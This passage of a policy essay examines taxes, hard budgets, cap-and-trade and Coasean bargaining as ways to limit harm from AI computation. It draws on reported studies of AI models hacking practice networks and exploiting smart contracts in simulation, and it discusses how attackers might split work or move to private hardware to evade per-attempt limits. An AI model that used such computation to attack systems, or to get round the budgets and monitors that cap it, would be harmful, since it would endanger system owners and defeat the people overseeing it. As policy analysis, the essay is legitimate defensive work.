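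A charge at this rate would be correct by Pigou's rule but would change very little, because few people ask questions worth less than a hundredth of a cent to them. The rate applies only to small changes in electricity use. An AI that took a city's whole power supply would do much more than five cents of harm per kilowatt-hour, because it would take power from hospitals and water pumps. Nobody has measured harm on that scale, so today's figures are little help in pricing the disaster in the Riemann story.

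Within one model, energy follows computation closely. Oviedo and colleagues found that queries about 15 times as long used about 13 times as much energy. Token counts are harder to compare between models. For queries of similar length, they estimated that the median query used 0.06 watt-hours on one open model, Mixtral 8x22B, and 0.39 on another, Llama 3.1 405B.

The harm done by each kilowatt-hour of electricity also varies widely. Garland and Heneghan list emissions of 41 grams per kilowatt-hour in France, 384 in the United States and 671 in India. Local pollution varies too. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply near a data centre in Memphis after the AI company xAI installed gas turbines there. Bornstein and Bedi object to a flat electricity tax because it would penalise data centres that run on clean power. A tax on tokens would have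 the same fault, and would also treat efficient and wasteful models alike. Power stations and data centres already have meters, so governments could tax emissions directly instead of using computation as a proxy.

A fixed charge per question would also go out of date quickly. Google cut the energy used by its median prompt by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025.

### Success at hacking tasks

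Extra computation also makes models better at breaking into computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this with practice tasks in isolated environments. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses its results for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model attempted 71 tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and was told whether it had succeeded. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit.

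AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the tokens used raises the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Attempts with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI's later report, *More compute, more capability*, adds that the newest models scored higher still with 100 million tokens or more.

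Gains may eventually fall below the logarithmic curve. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four AI agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems' work kept improving, but past a point each tenfold increase in tokens brought a smaller improvement than the last.

As the token limit rises, the length of task that a model can complete grows much faster than its success rate on a fixed set of tasks. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token limit twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, increased this length about sevenfold, from about two hours to 14.

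This difference matters for a tax. If harm depends on how many ordinary targets a model can break into, it may roughly follow the logarithmic curve. If the worst harm comes from operations that would take a person days or weeks, harm could rise almost in proportion to computation, or faster. AISI's results measure skill, not harm, so they don't show which of these is right.

One of the longer tests simulates an attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a hard budget of 25 million would have prevented every complete attack in that test. A modest charge probably wouldn't have, because 30 million tokens cost less than about $40 at the prices AISI paid. A 25-million-token budget would also rule out some valuable work. AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software,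 which would have taken an engineer weeks.

### What a logarithmic curve means for a price

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If its success follows a logarithmic curve between those points, the chance of success with n million tokens is

p(n) = 0.05 + 0.0777 ln(n/2).

Each doubling of tokens adds about 5.4 percentage points to the success rate. If every success does $1,000 of damage, going from 2 million to 4 million tokens adds about $54 of expected harm, and so does going from 25 million to 50 million. The second step adds more than twelve times as many tokens, so each added token accounts for less than a twelfth as much expected harm.

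The right tax per token would therefore fall as a run got longer. The earlier argument for a rising charge depended on harm growing faster and faster with computation, but on this curve its growth slows. A flat rate would be too low for short attacks and too high for long ones. A falling rate would be risky, though, because it would charge the least per token for the longest runs, which are the ones that might reach a much more valuable target.

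The curve also shows how an attacker would respond to a price. Suppose the attacker gains $1,000 from a success, chooses the number of tokens in advance and pays for all of them. The stopping calculation for an internal charge works here too. At a price of λ dollars per million tokens, the attacker stops at

n = 77.7/λ.

At $1.55 per million tokens, an attacker would buy about 50 million tokens for $78 and have a 30% chance of success. Doubling the price halves the number of tokens but lowers the chance only to about 25%. The attack stays profitable until the price reaches about $27 per million. If the attacker stood to gain $1 million, the price would have to be about $27,000 per million to make the attack unprofitable.

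A charge for energy would be far too small to deter even the first attacker. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, use a mid-range estimate of 0.0005 watt-hours per token a model writes. At $0.052 per kilowatt-hour, the tax would be 2.6 cents per million tokens, about a thousandth of the price needed to deter that attacker. A government could set a higher rate to discourage hacking, but everyone else who used the model would pay it too.

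Price matters more to some attackers than to others. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on its tests, argues that cost is a real barrier for groups with little money that try many targets and don't need to succeed against any particular one. Such a group has to pay for all its failures and can expect only a small gain from each attempt.

### Theft from smart contracts

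A smart contract is a program that holds and transfers cryptocurrency automatically, so researchers can put a dollar value on a flaw in one by working out how much a thief could take. In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for such flaws in simulated copies of real contracts, without putting real money at risk.

In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 examined 2,849 recently launched smart contracts with no known flaws, at a total cost of $3,476, or an average of $1.22 each. It found two flaws, worth $3,694 together. A thief would have made a profit of $218, which a 7% tax on the computation would have turned into a loss.

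Irregular describes this kind of attacker, and the result is good evidence that a charge can deter some harmful uses. But the tax works only because the profit was small. Across four generations of Anthropic's Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful theft fell by about two-thirds (Xiao and colleagues give both 65.8% and 70.2%). They calculate that an attacker could carry out 3.4 times as many thefts on the same computing budget as six months earlier. If the cost of the whole scan fell by the same factor, to about $1,020, a tax would have to exceed 260% to make the scan unprofitable.

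Litowitz and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between late 2021 and late 2024. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved more consistently by solving harder tasks, and solving them more reliably, than by using fewer tokens. Hacking was one of the areas with the largest token savings.

As models become more efficient, an ordinary question causes less pollution, but a token used for theft can do more damage. The right charge therefore falls for pollution but can rise for theft, so a government that used one rate for both would get at least one of them wrong.

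The losses were much larger on contracts that thieves had attacked. Xiao and colleagues collected 405 such contracts from 2020 to 2025, and ten models together exploited 207 of them, for $550.1 million in simulated theft. Some of those attacks might have appeared in the models' training data, so the researchers also analyzed later attacks separately. Three models exploited 19 of the contracts involved, taking up to $4.6 million. Since Xiao and colleagues chose contracts known to be vulnerable, these totals don't measure how much a thief would spend searching for vulnerable contracts.

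Two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. From one of them, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Claude exploited the same flaw in more pools of money. A charge large enough to ruin the $218 business would be trivial compared with a theft of that size.

Xiao and colleagues also looked for features that predicted the size of a loss, using 48 contracts that thieves had attacked since the start of 2025. Longer and more complicated code did not lead to larger losses, with all the correlations between −0.10 and −0.02. The time between a contract's launch and the attack was also a weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.195, which explains less than 4% of the variation. The loss seemed to depend mainly on how much money the contract held.

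The researchers didn't test whether larger losses took more tokens. Complicated code presumably takes more computation to analyse, so the results for complexity are indirect evidence that computation would also predict losses poorly. In the scan of 2,849 contracts, only two runs led to theft. If every run had cost the same $1.22, the R² would have been zero, as in the ten-question example. The amount of money in a contract predicts losses better, and anyone can look it up on the blockchain.

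Anthropic repeated the test in 2026, giving each model eight tries at each of 12 contracts that thieves had attacked since January. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The simulated takings had doubled about every 0.7 months among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, and every 1.1 months among earlier ones. With so few contracts, one rich target can change the total greatly, and the trend may not last. Even so, a charge set from the 2025 results would have been badly out of date within months.

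### Computation that prevents harm

The same models can find flaws for people who want to fix them. In the smart-contract study, the computation cost very little, but it protected people only when somebody could act on the discovery. The researchers tried to rescue the money exposed by one of the two new flaws, but an independent volunteer recovered it first and returned it to its owners. The researchers could not find a way to contact the developer of the other contract, and a real thief took about $1,000 four days after the AI found that flaw.

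Defending a network can be cheap as well. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) set AI attackers against simulated networks. The attackers' success ranged from 41% to 100% when the networks were undefended and from zero to 55% when they had AI defenders. On one set of networks, the best defences cost as little as $1.31 a session and stopped the attackers from reaching any targets.

A charge on all computation would also make this protection more expensive. How much that matters depends on who benefits. A company that defends its own network gets much of the benefit itself and would probably pay a small tax willingly. But customers whose records are on the network also benefit, and the company may ignore their share when it decides how much to spend. The right policy could therefore be to tax the attacker's chip-hours and subsidize the defender's, even when both run the same model.

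### Where more computation changes little

Extra computation improves some kinds of answer much more than others. McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models on mathematics, medicine, software and general expert knowledge. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on hard mathematics problems by 11.7 percentage points. On difficult health questions, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

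AISI suggests that more computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. Health questions offer few such checks. McFadyen and colleagues warn that the flat result may partly reflect how they ran and graded the test. If AISI's explanation is right, a charge or budget would mainly limit harms that require long, checkable work, such as hacking, and would do little about harmful advice that a model can give straight away.

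The tests also show that people could sometimes evade a limit on each attempt by splitting up the work. On a broad exam of expert knowledge, one long attempt solved about 42% of the questions, while ten shorter attempts with the same total budget solved about 61%. A question counted as solved if any of the ten answers was right, so a user would still have to recognise the right one. On the mathematics problems, ten attempts did slightly better than one, 65% against 63%, but only when the total budget was close to the maximum. A limit on each attempt is therefore harder to evade when every attempt needs a lot of computation before it makes progress. McFadyen and colleagues didn't include hacking in this comparison.

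The evidence on harm from answers is limited. The hacking results come from practice tasks, and AISI says it ran too few of them to estimate success rates precisely. The thefts were simulated, and smart contracts are unusual because a flaw has an immediate cash value. None of these studies measured persuasion or help with weapons. To calculate an R² between computation and harm, researchers would need a large sample of real requests, with the number of tokens each one used and the damage that followed. AI companies already count the tokens for billing, but they seldom find out what people did with the answers.

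## What happens when users or companies are charged for AI computation?

In 2023 the economics blog Marginal Revolution published a proposal to tax AI use for safety. *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)* suggested a small tax on every API call, which is a request that a program sends to a language model over the internet. Most people then used AI by typing a message and reading the reply. The model did nothing between messages, so users could take as long as they liked to think, and could close the chat if they disliked what they read. Slesinsky was worried about people who ran models in an unsupervised loop. A loop makes many more calls than a person does, so whoever ran it would pay much more tax.

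### Fewer calls to a bigger model

Mowshowitz objected in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that a flat tax on calls would encourage people to make fewer calls to more powerful models. Suppose a customer can finish a job with 100 calls to a small model at a tenth of a cent each, or with a single 50-cent call to a much larger one. Without a tax, the customer uses the small model, which costs 10 cents in total. With a tax of one cent per call, the small model costs $1.10 and the large one costs 51 cents, so the customer switches. Any tax above about 0.4 cents per call has this effect. If pre-tax prices are proportional to computation, the customer now uses five times as much computation.

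Mowshowitz thought any tax on using models should be proportional to computation. In this example, such a tax would raise both costs by the same percentage, so the small model would remain cheaper.

A company could also avoid a tax on calls by putting the whole loop inside one call. Reasoning models now do something similar, for unrelated reasons. DeepSeek's model averages 86,100 tokens per response on very hard mathematics problems at high effort. The tax on a response of that length would be one cent, while someone who exchanged twenty short messages with the same model would owe 20 cents. The tax would then fall most heavily on the supervised use that Slesinsky considered fairly safe. It would still apply to many agents, because an agent that uses tools usually makes a new call after each result.

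Slesinsky also suggested a minimum reaction time, so that AI systems could not respond to each other much faster than people can follow. This would favour large models too. If 20 calls to a small model take half a second each and one call to a large model takes 30 seconds, the small model finishes first, in 10 seconds. With a minimum of five seconds per call, the small model would take 100 seconds and the large one still 30.

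Mowshowitz doubted that a tax on use could stop a dangerous AI, since tax authorities act far too slowly and an AI that has escaped human control won't pay taxes. It would be better to tax training, with a tax that rises faster than the computation used. If the tax were the square of the computation, a developer would owe 100 for one training run of 10 units, but only 10 in total for ten runs of one unit each. This would give developers a reason to build smaller models. But they can pause training and resume it from a saved copy, so the law would have to define a single run carefully.

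### Revenue, jobs and harm

Most later proposals address AI's economic effects instead. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, and the government would lose much of it if AI replaced many workers. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend relying more on taxes on consumption, including AI services. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose adding a percentage to the price of tokens. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would fund public jobs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Bornstein and Bedi designed their cap-and-trade scheme to address harm more directly, in this case pollution, though they also want to help small companies compete.

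| Proposal | What it charges for | When | Who measures | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slesinsky | Each call to a model | At the call | Not specified | Less unsupervised use |
| Irwin and colleagues | Tokens, as a percentage of their price | Sale to the final user | The cloud company running the model | Revenue and equality |
| Korinek and Lockwood | AI services for consumers | Retail sale | The seller, as with a sales tax | Revenue |
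| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Tokens or AI revenue, whichever yields more | Sale | The AI company | Jobs |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for running models, beyond a free allowance | Yearly | Presumably a governing body | Lower emissions |

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys the field and gives three reasons to tax AI: discouraging harm, sharing costs and gains more fairly, and paying for regulators. These goals can conflict, because a tax that raised a lot of money would have to leave most of the harmful activity in place. Faivre and Cen also think that taxes may be unsuitable for some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

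The revenue proposals would do little to deter misuse. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the tax in the AI Tax and Work Protection Act would start at 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue. With a 2% tax, the attacker in the earlier example, who stood to gain $1,000, would buy about 49 million tokens instead of 50 million, and the chance of success would fall by only about 0.15 percentage points. The rate would rise with unemployment, so it would be lowest when jobs were plentiful, even if the models had become very dangerous.

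A tax on computation might become law when a direct limit could not. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority, while other bills often need a larger one.

### Taxing an input

Korinek and Lockwood would exempt AI that businesses use in manufacturing or research, and Irwin and colleagues agree that only final users should pay. They rely on a theorem by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that a government able to tax finished goods should not tax inputs, because doing so makes production wasteful. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, applies this to computation, which is an input to activities such as drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection.

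For example, suppose a drug company can screen a set of molecules with $100 of computation or $105 of laboratory work. A 10% tax on computation raises the cost of computation to $110, so the company uses the laboratory. Society spends $5 more to get the same result, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished drug would raise money without changing how the company screens molecules.

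Externalities are the exception. If $100 of computation also does $8 of harm to other people, its full cost is $108, which makes the laboratory the cheaper method. Under Pigou's rule, the company should pay an $8 charge, which leads it to choose the laboratory.

Albrecht accepts the rule but thinks computation may deserve a subsidy instead, because chip-makers may learn from experience how to make cheaper chips and inventors in other industries can build on AI. Albrecht is wary of such arguments on either side, because anyone can assert an externality to support a policy they already like.

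The theorem is a good reason not to tax computation for revenue, but it doesn't justify ignoring harm. A safety charge and a revenue tax would therefore apply to almost opposite groups. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe would pay the revenue tax, while a company that runs a huge search on thousands of machines would be exempt as a business user. That search is much closer to the dangerous oracle that a safety charge is meant to restrain.

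The exemption also makes the tax less useful for protecting jobs, because a bank that replaces its clerks with AI is buying tokens as a business input and so would be exempt. Tom Steyer proposed the reverse while running for governor of California. His tax, a fraction of a cent, would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers", according to a spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

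### What to count

Irwin and colleagues also considered taxing FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that a chip performs. If a company found a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half as many FLOPs, its tax would fall by half even though the output would replace just as much human work, so they prefer to tax tokens. But a tax meant to address pollution should fall in this case, because half as many operations use roughly half as much electricity.

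Some units for charging for computation are bad for every purpose. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September 2026, would tax AI use. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, noticed that the bill charges for computational processing but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. A yes-or-no answer that took a million chip-hours to find would fit in one unit, while a ten-megabyte video clip made in a minute would fill 1,000.

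Companies could also misreport how many tokens they use. The same text can be split into tokens in several valid ways, and outsiders can't see the tokens a model uses while reasoning. A company could also secretly replace an expensive model with a cheap one. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model check the count against its own records. If that failed, the charge would be a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generates its answers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that how to carry out the first two methods is still an unsolved problem, so governments would need the inspections today.

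Charging the same tax for every run of a model would be especially unsuitable for containment, because nobody would save anything by stopping an unusually long run early. If the cloud company also owns the model, it would be checking its own figures. But these problems matter less when the aim is revenue. Irwin and colleagues' tax is a percentage of what customers pay, so inspectors could learn most of what they need from ordinary sales records.

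### Cap-and-trade

Bornstein and Bedi would give each large AI company free annual allowances for the power it uses to run models. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later, and would pay a severe penalty for exceeding what they held. The scheme excludes training. A company's allowance would be

A = O × B × C,

where O is the amount of computation it does, B is a benchmark for the power that each unit of computation should need, and C is an adjustment, normally 1.

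They prove that companies would compute less under this scheme. In their model, a company that does x units of computation loses 1/xᵏ from imperfect answers and pays ax for the computation. If k = 1 and a = 0.01, its total cost is lowest at x = 10. If allowances trade at 0.01 per unit of computation, each unit effectively costs 0.02, and the best x falls to about 7.1. The size of the free allowance doesn't change this, because a company that computes less can sell what it doesn't use.

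But the proof treats each company's allowance as fixed, while the formula gives more allowances to companies that compute more. Suppose these extra allowances arrive soon after the computation. A company at the benchmark then gets back one allowance for each one it uses, so the scheme has no effect and the company returns to x = 10. If a company needs 20% less power than the benchmark, each unit of computation earns it the right to do 1.25 more, which lowers its effective cost to 0.0075 per unit and raises its best choice to about 11.5.

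The scheme would still reward companies for using less power per unit. But the governing body could limit total computation only by fixing the total number of allowances or lowering the benchmark faster than use grew. Even a fixed total would not limit any single run, because one company could buy enough allowances for an enormous search.

### What governments have enacted

The enacted charges that Faivre and Cen describe apply to electricity. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Ohio's utilities regulator requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts therefore pays for 85 even if it uses only 60. The rule protects other customers from paying for unused equipment but gives the data centre little reason to compute less.

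The token taxes remain proposals. The U.S. Congress referred the AI Tax and Work Protection Act to two House committees. Kelly's bill had no co-sponsors the day after its introduction, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Some groups want to prevent such taxes. ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model bill for US states, declares that special taxes on AI distort markets and discourage innovation.

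Governments subsidise computation through sales tax exemptions, property tax reductions and faster write-offs for equipment (Ramzanali, 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all of this was for AI. A government that wanted less computation could start by removing these subsidies, which would not require counting tokens.

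### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

As tokens have become cheaper, customers have used more of them and spent more overall. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Analysts at the consultancy Bain found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. At half the price, 5.5 times as many tokens cost 2.75 times as much.

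Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that coal use had soared after steam engines became more efficient. Use of computation could rise in the same way under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, because rewarding efficiency makes computation cheaper to supply.

If the lower price had caused all of the growth that Bain measured, a 10% tax would cut customers' use by about 21%. But Bain's analysts also credit better models, which customers trust with longer tasks, so the real effect is probably much smaller. Falling prices also offset a tax. When prices halve every year, a 10% tax only returns customers to the price they paid about 50 days earlier. Mowshowitz predicted in 2023 that a tax would gain a little time at best.

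Another difficulty is that the person using the AI often doesn't pay for it. Companies such as Meta and Amazon encouraged employees to use more AI, and some employees competed to use as many tokens as possible. Uber spent its whole AI budget in the first four months of 2026 and then limited spending to $1,500 per employee per month. This hard budget in money suggests that the price alone did not restrain employees enough, but it is far too large to prevent misuse. One employee's monthly allowance would pay for 150 of AISI's longer hacking attempts, at about $10 each.

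### Budgets for agents

Charging may fail because nobody is watching the price. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two AI agents that got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days before the engineers received a bill for $47,000. Slesinsky wanted to discourage this kind of unattended loop, but a cost of about $4,300 a day did not stop it. A 10% tax would have added $4,700 to a bill that nobody had seen. If the agents spent money at a steady rate, a hard budget of $500 would have stopped them in about three hours.

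Ye and Tan propose giving every agent a formal contract that specifies its inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resources, time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions. A separate program counts what the agent uses and halts it when it reaches a limit, whether or not the agent cooperates. An agent can pass work to others, but their budgets can't add up to more than its own. An agent with 100,000 tokens could give three others 30,000 each but not 40,000 each. This prevents an agent from exceeding its limit by splitting up the work, although a person could still set up several separate contracts.

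In the main experiment, one agent wrote programs to solve 70 coding problems and another tested them and asked for changes. With a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, the agents used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem and solved 37. With no token budget and up to six rounds, they used an average of 34,606 tokens and solved 42. Ye and Tan point out that the difference in success was not statistically significant, but with only 70 problems the test could easily have missed a real drop in success. Average use was far below 50,000 tokens, so most of the reduction probably came from the limit on rounds and from telling the agents to use fewer tokens.

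A second experiment, on 50 research topics, exposed a weakness in the hard budget. One agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. The monitor receives a call's token count only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but can't interrupt the current one. A cap on the length of each response would reduce the overrun. If an oracle might do all its work in one large call, the operator would need a limit that could stop the call partway through.

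The other two experiments tested how limits affect quality. On 50 logic puzzles, models with no extended reasoning and 30 seconds to answer solved 70%, while models with moderate reasoning and 90 seconds solved 86%. In 24 simulated crises, agents with limits used 23% fewer tokens than agents without limits to write public messages of about the same quality. One agent without limits kept evaluating its own work and never submitted anything. These tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, which are small and now old, but a monitor that counts tokens from outside the model doesn't depend on which model is used.

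### Computers that nobody taxes

Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and run it without buying tokens. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax a company that deploys such a model only if the company uses it to reduce workforce costs. Someone who used one at home to attack a bank would owe no tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. Mowshowitz had warned that reliably taxing AI on private computers would require drastic worldwide surveillance.

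Companies can also move, and Albrecht expects a US tax on computation to send training runs to places such as Canada or the Gulf states. A token tax avoids part of this problem because it depends on where the customer is, not where the chips are. But a customer can buy through another country, and Mowshowitz imagined the Cayman Islands refusing to collect the tax and selling AI services to everyone else. Countries that tax American AI companies might also face retaliation, as when the United States threatened tariffs over digital services taxes. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate.

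The most dangerous way to avoid the tax is to switch to private hardware, where no company can refuse a request, or notice a suspicious pattern and close the account. Suppose a company sells tokens for $2 per million, and running an equally good open-weight model on private hardware costs $3. A 10% tax raises the company's price to $2.20 and gives nobody a reason to switch, but any tax above 50% makes the open model cheaper. The attack in the earlier example stays profitable until the price reaches about $27 per million tokens, so the attacker would switch long before the tax was high enough to deter them.

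## Could the people affected bargain with the AI's operator instead?

A tax on computation requires an official to estimate the harm and set a rate. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960) argued that the people involved could sometimes solve the problem themselves by making a deal. Restraining whoever causes the harm, as economists who followed Pigou sought to do, also does harm. One of Coase's examples is a confectioner whose noisy machinery disturbed a doctor at work. The question is whether the noise hurts the doctor more than silencing the machinery would hurt the confectioner.

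### A bargain over chip-hours

Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. A third steer destroys another $3 of crops. If the rancher has to pay for damage, the third steer costs an extra $3. If the rancher doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer up to $3 to keep the herd at two, so keeping the third steer means giving up that $3. Either way, the rancher keeps the steer only if it brings in at least $3 more than its other costs.

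The same reasoning applies to computation. In the earlier example, a company that could ignore the $3 of harm done by each chip-hour used 800 chip-hours, although 500 would have been best for everyone together. Suppose all the harm falls on one neighbour. If the company has the right to compute as much as it likes, the neighbour can pay it to stop at 500. The company would give up $450 of profit and the neighbour would avoid $900 of harm, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off.

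If the neighbour has the right to forbid the work, the company has to buy permission. The first 500 chip-hours bring the company $2,750 in profit and do $1,500 of harm, so any price between those amounts leaves both better off. They won't agree on another 100 chip-hours, which would add $250 in profit and $300 of harm. The company therefore uses 500 chip-hours whoever holds the right, as it would under the correct tax. The law determines only who pays whom, and no official has to work out the tax rate.

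Because the deal is with the operator and not the AI, an operator who promises to stop at 500 chip-hours still needs a way to meter the AI's computation and make the AI comply, such as an internal charge or a hard budget.

Economists call Coase's result the Coase theorem. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2020) lists the conditions it needs. Both sides must be rational, know what the other stands to gain or lose, and value the right equally whether or not they already hold it. The money that changes hands must not alter what they want, and bargaining must cost nothing.

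Coase called that last assumption "very unrealistic". People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. In a Nobel Prize lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Coase described the theorem as a "stepping stone" towards studying economies in which bargaining has costs. The law matters a great deal in such economies, because bargaining around a bad rule is often too expensive. Coase thought that regulation could well be the better solution when smoke affects many people, and that sometimes doing nothing would be best.

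People often make efficient deals under easy conditions. Deryugina and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which one participant had the right to choose how much everyone earned, and the others could offer money for a different choice. When everybody knew the possible payments, 89.5% of 114 decisions were efficient. The rate was substantially lower when participants had limited information or two of them shared control.

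### Too many victims, or none that anyone can find

Suppose the $900 of harm falls on 9,000 people, who lose ten cents each. If it costs a dollar to contact each person and get their agreement, the deal costs $9,000 to arrange and is worth only $450 to everyone together.

Even when contacting people is cheap, each person would like the others to pay. Suppose 100 neighbours would each lose $9 from the extra 300 chip-hours, and the company will give up those hours for $450. If 60 neighbours pay $7.50 each, any one of them could drop out and the other 59 would still find the deal worthwhile. People therefore have a reason to drop out until only 51 remain, the smallest group that can pay $450 and still gain anything. Each of the 51 pays $8.82 and gains only 18 cents, so nobody would go to the meeting if attending cost 20 cents.

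Dixit and Olson (1997) used this kind of argument in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* to show that tiny costs can prevent an efficient deal when people are free to stay away. Paltseva and Ellingsen find in *Confining the Coase Theorem* that two parties reach an efficient contract, but larger groups may not if joining the negotiations is voluntary. In an experiment based on Dixit and Olson's model, Hong and Lim (2016) found that voluntary participation reduced efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, particularly in larger groups.

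Giving the right to the neighbours replaces this problem with another, because the company then needs permission from all 100. Each would suffer $15 of harm from the first 500 chip-hours. If 99 of them ask for $15, the last can hold out for $1,000 and the company will still make a profit. But if everyone holds out for even $30, the total is $3,000, which is more than the $2,750 the work is worth to the company, so there is no deal.

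Most of the substantial real bargains that Deryugina and colleagues found involved a government or an environmental group acting for many people. The city council of Santa Maria, California, taxed residents near a foul-smelling cattle feedlot and used the money to pay its owner to close. France, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands jointly paid a French potassium mine to put less salt into the Rhine, although the Dutch recalled their ambassador from France during the negotiations. Sometimes a company buys out everyone affected. In 2002 American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, after residents became worried about pollution from its coal-fired power station. An AI company could likewise buy out the neighbours of a data centre with its own gas turbines.

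People harmed by an oracle's answers could not bargain with its operator, because nobody can list them in advance. The victims of a poisoning or an epidemic don't know they are affected until it is too late to bargain, and people who haven't been born can't bargain at all. A government could negotiate for all these people, but it would first have to estimate the harm, which bargaining was supposed to make unnecessary.

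Often nobody can tell which activity caused the harm. EconPort's *Problems with Coasian Remedies* gives the example of a shrinking stock of fish, which a textile mill, disease or predators may have reduced. Similarly, a bank might lose money to thieves who had asked three companies' AI models for help, even if none of the answers was dangerous alone. The bank wouldn't know which company it should have paid, or for what.

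### What each side keeps to itself

Two people who can easily find each other may still fail to agree, because each has a reason to bluff. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller and a buyer who don't know what price the other would accept. Suppose the seller is a neighbour who can forbid a computation that would do them harm c, and the buyer is an operator to whom the computation is worth v. Each knows only their own number and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, in millions of dollars.

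Ideally, the computation would go ahead whenever v is greater than c. The average gain would then be

∫₀¹ ∫₀ᵛ (v − c) dc dv = 1/6,

or about $167,000.

Suppose the operator and the neighbour each write down a price at the same time. If the operator's offer is at least as high as the neighbour's demand, the computation goes ahead at the average of the two prices. Let c be the harm to the neighbour and v the value of the computation to the operator, both in millions of dollars. The neighbour's best strategy is to demand 2c/3 + 1/4, and the operator's is to offer 2v/3 + 1/12. If the harm is $400,000 and the computation is worth $600,000, the neighbour demands about $517,000 and the operator offers about $483,000, so they fail to agree and lose a possible gain of $200,000.

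With these strategies, the offer reaches the demand only if v − c is at least 1/4. If we write d for v − c, the average gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1,

which equals 9/64. This is 27/32 of the ideal 1/6, or about 84%. The two sides miss 7 out of every 16 worthwhile deals, but those are the deals with the least to gain.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure has a higher average gain in this case, as long as both sides are free to walk away and nobody else contributes money. A mediator could make honest reporting best for both sides by charging the operator c and paying the neighbour v. But the mediator would lose v − c on every deal. Counting cases with no deal, that loss averages 1/6, which equals the average gain from the deals. No smaller average subsidy would be enough to make a voluntary procedure always efficient. More generally, no voluntary procedure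 without a subsidy is always efficient if the possible values of v and c overlap and every value in each range could occur.

Both sides can do better if they know less, because each has less to hide and bluffing is less of a problem. In an example from *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023), the operator learns only whether v is above 1/3, and the neighbour only whether c is below 2/3. If both answers are yes, they trade at a price of 1/2. This captures 88.9% of the possible gain, and a finer set of categories captures 97.5%. But somebody would have to prevent the neighbour from finding out exactly how bad the harm was, which is hard to recommend for a dangerous technology.

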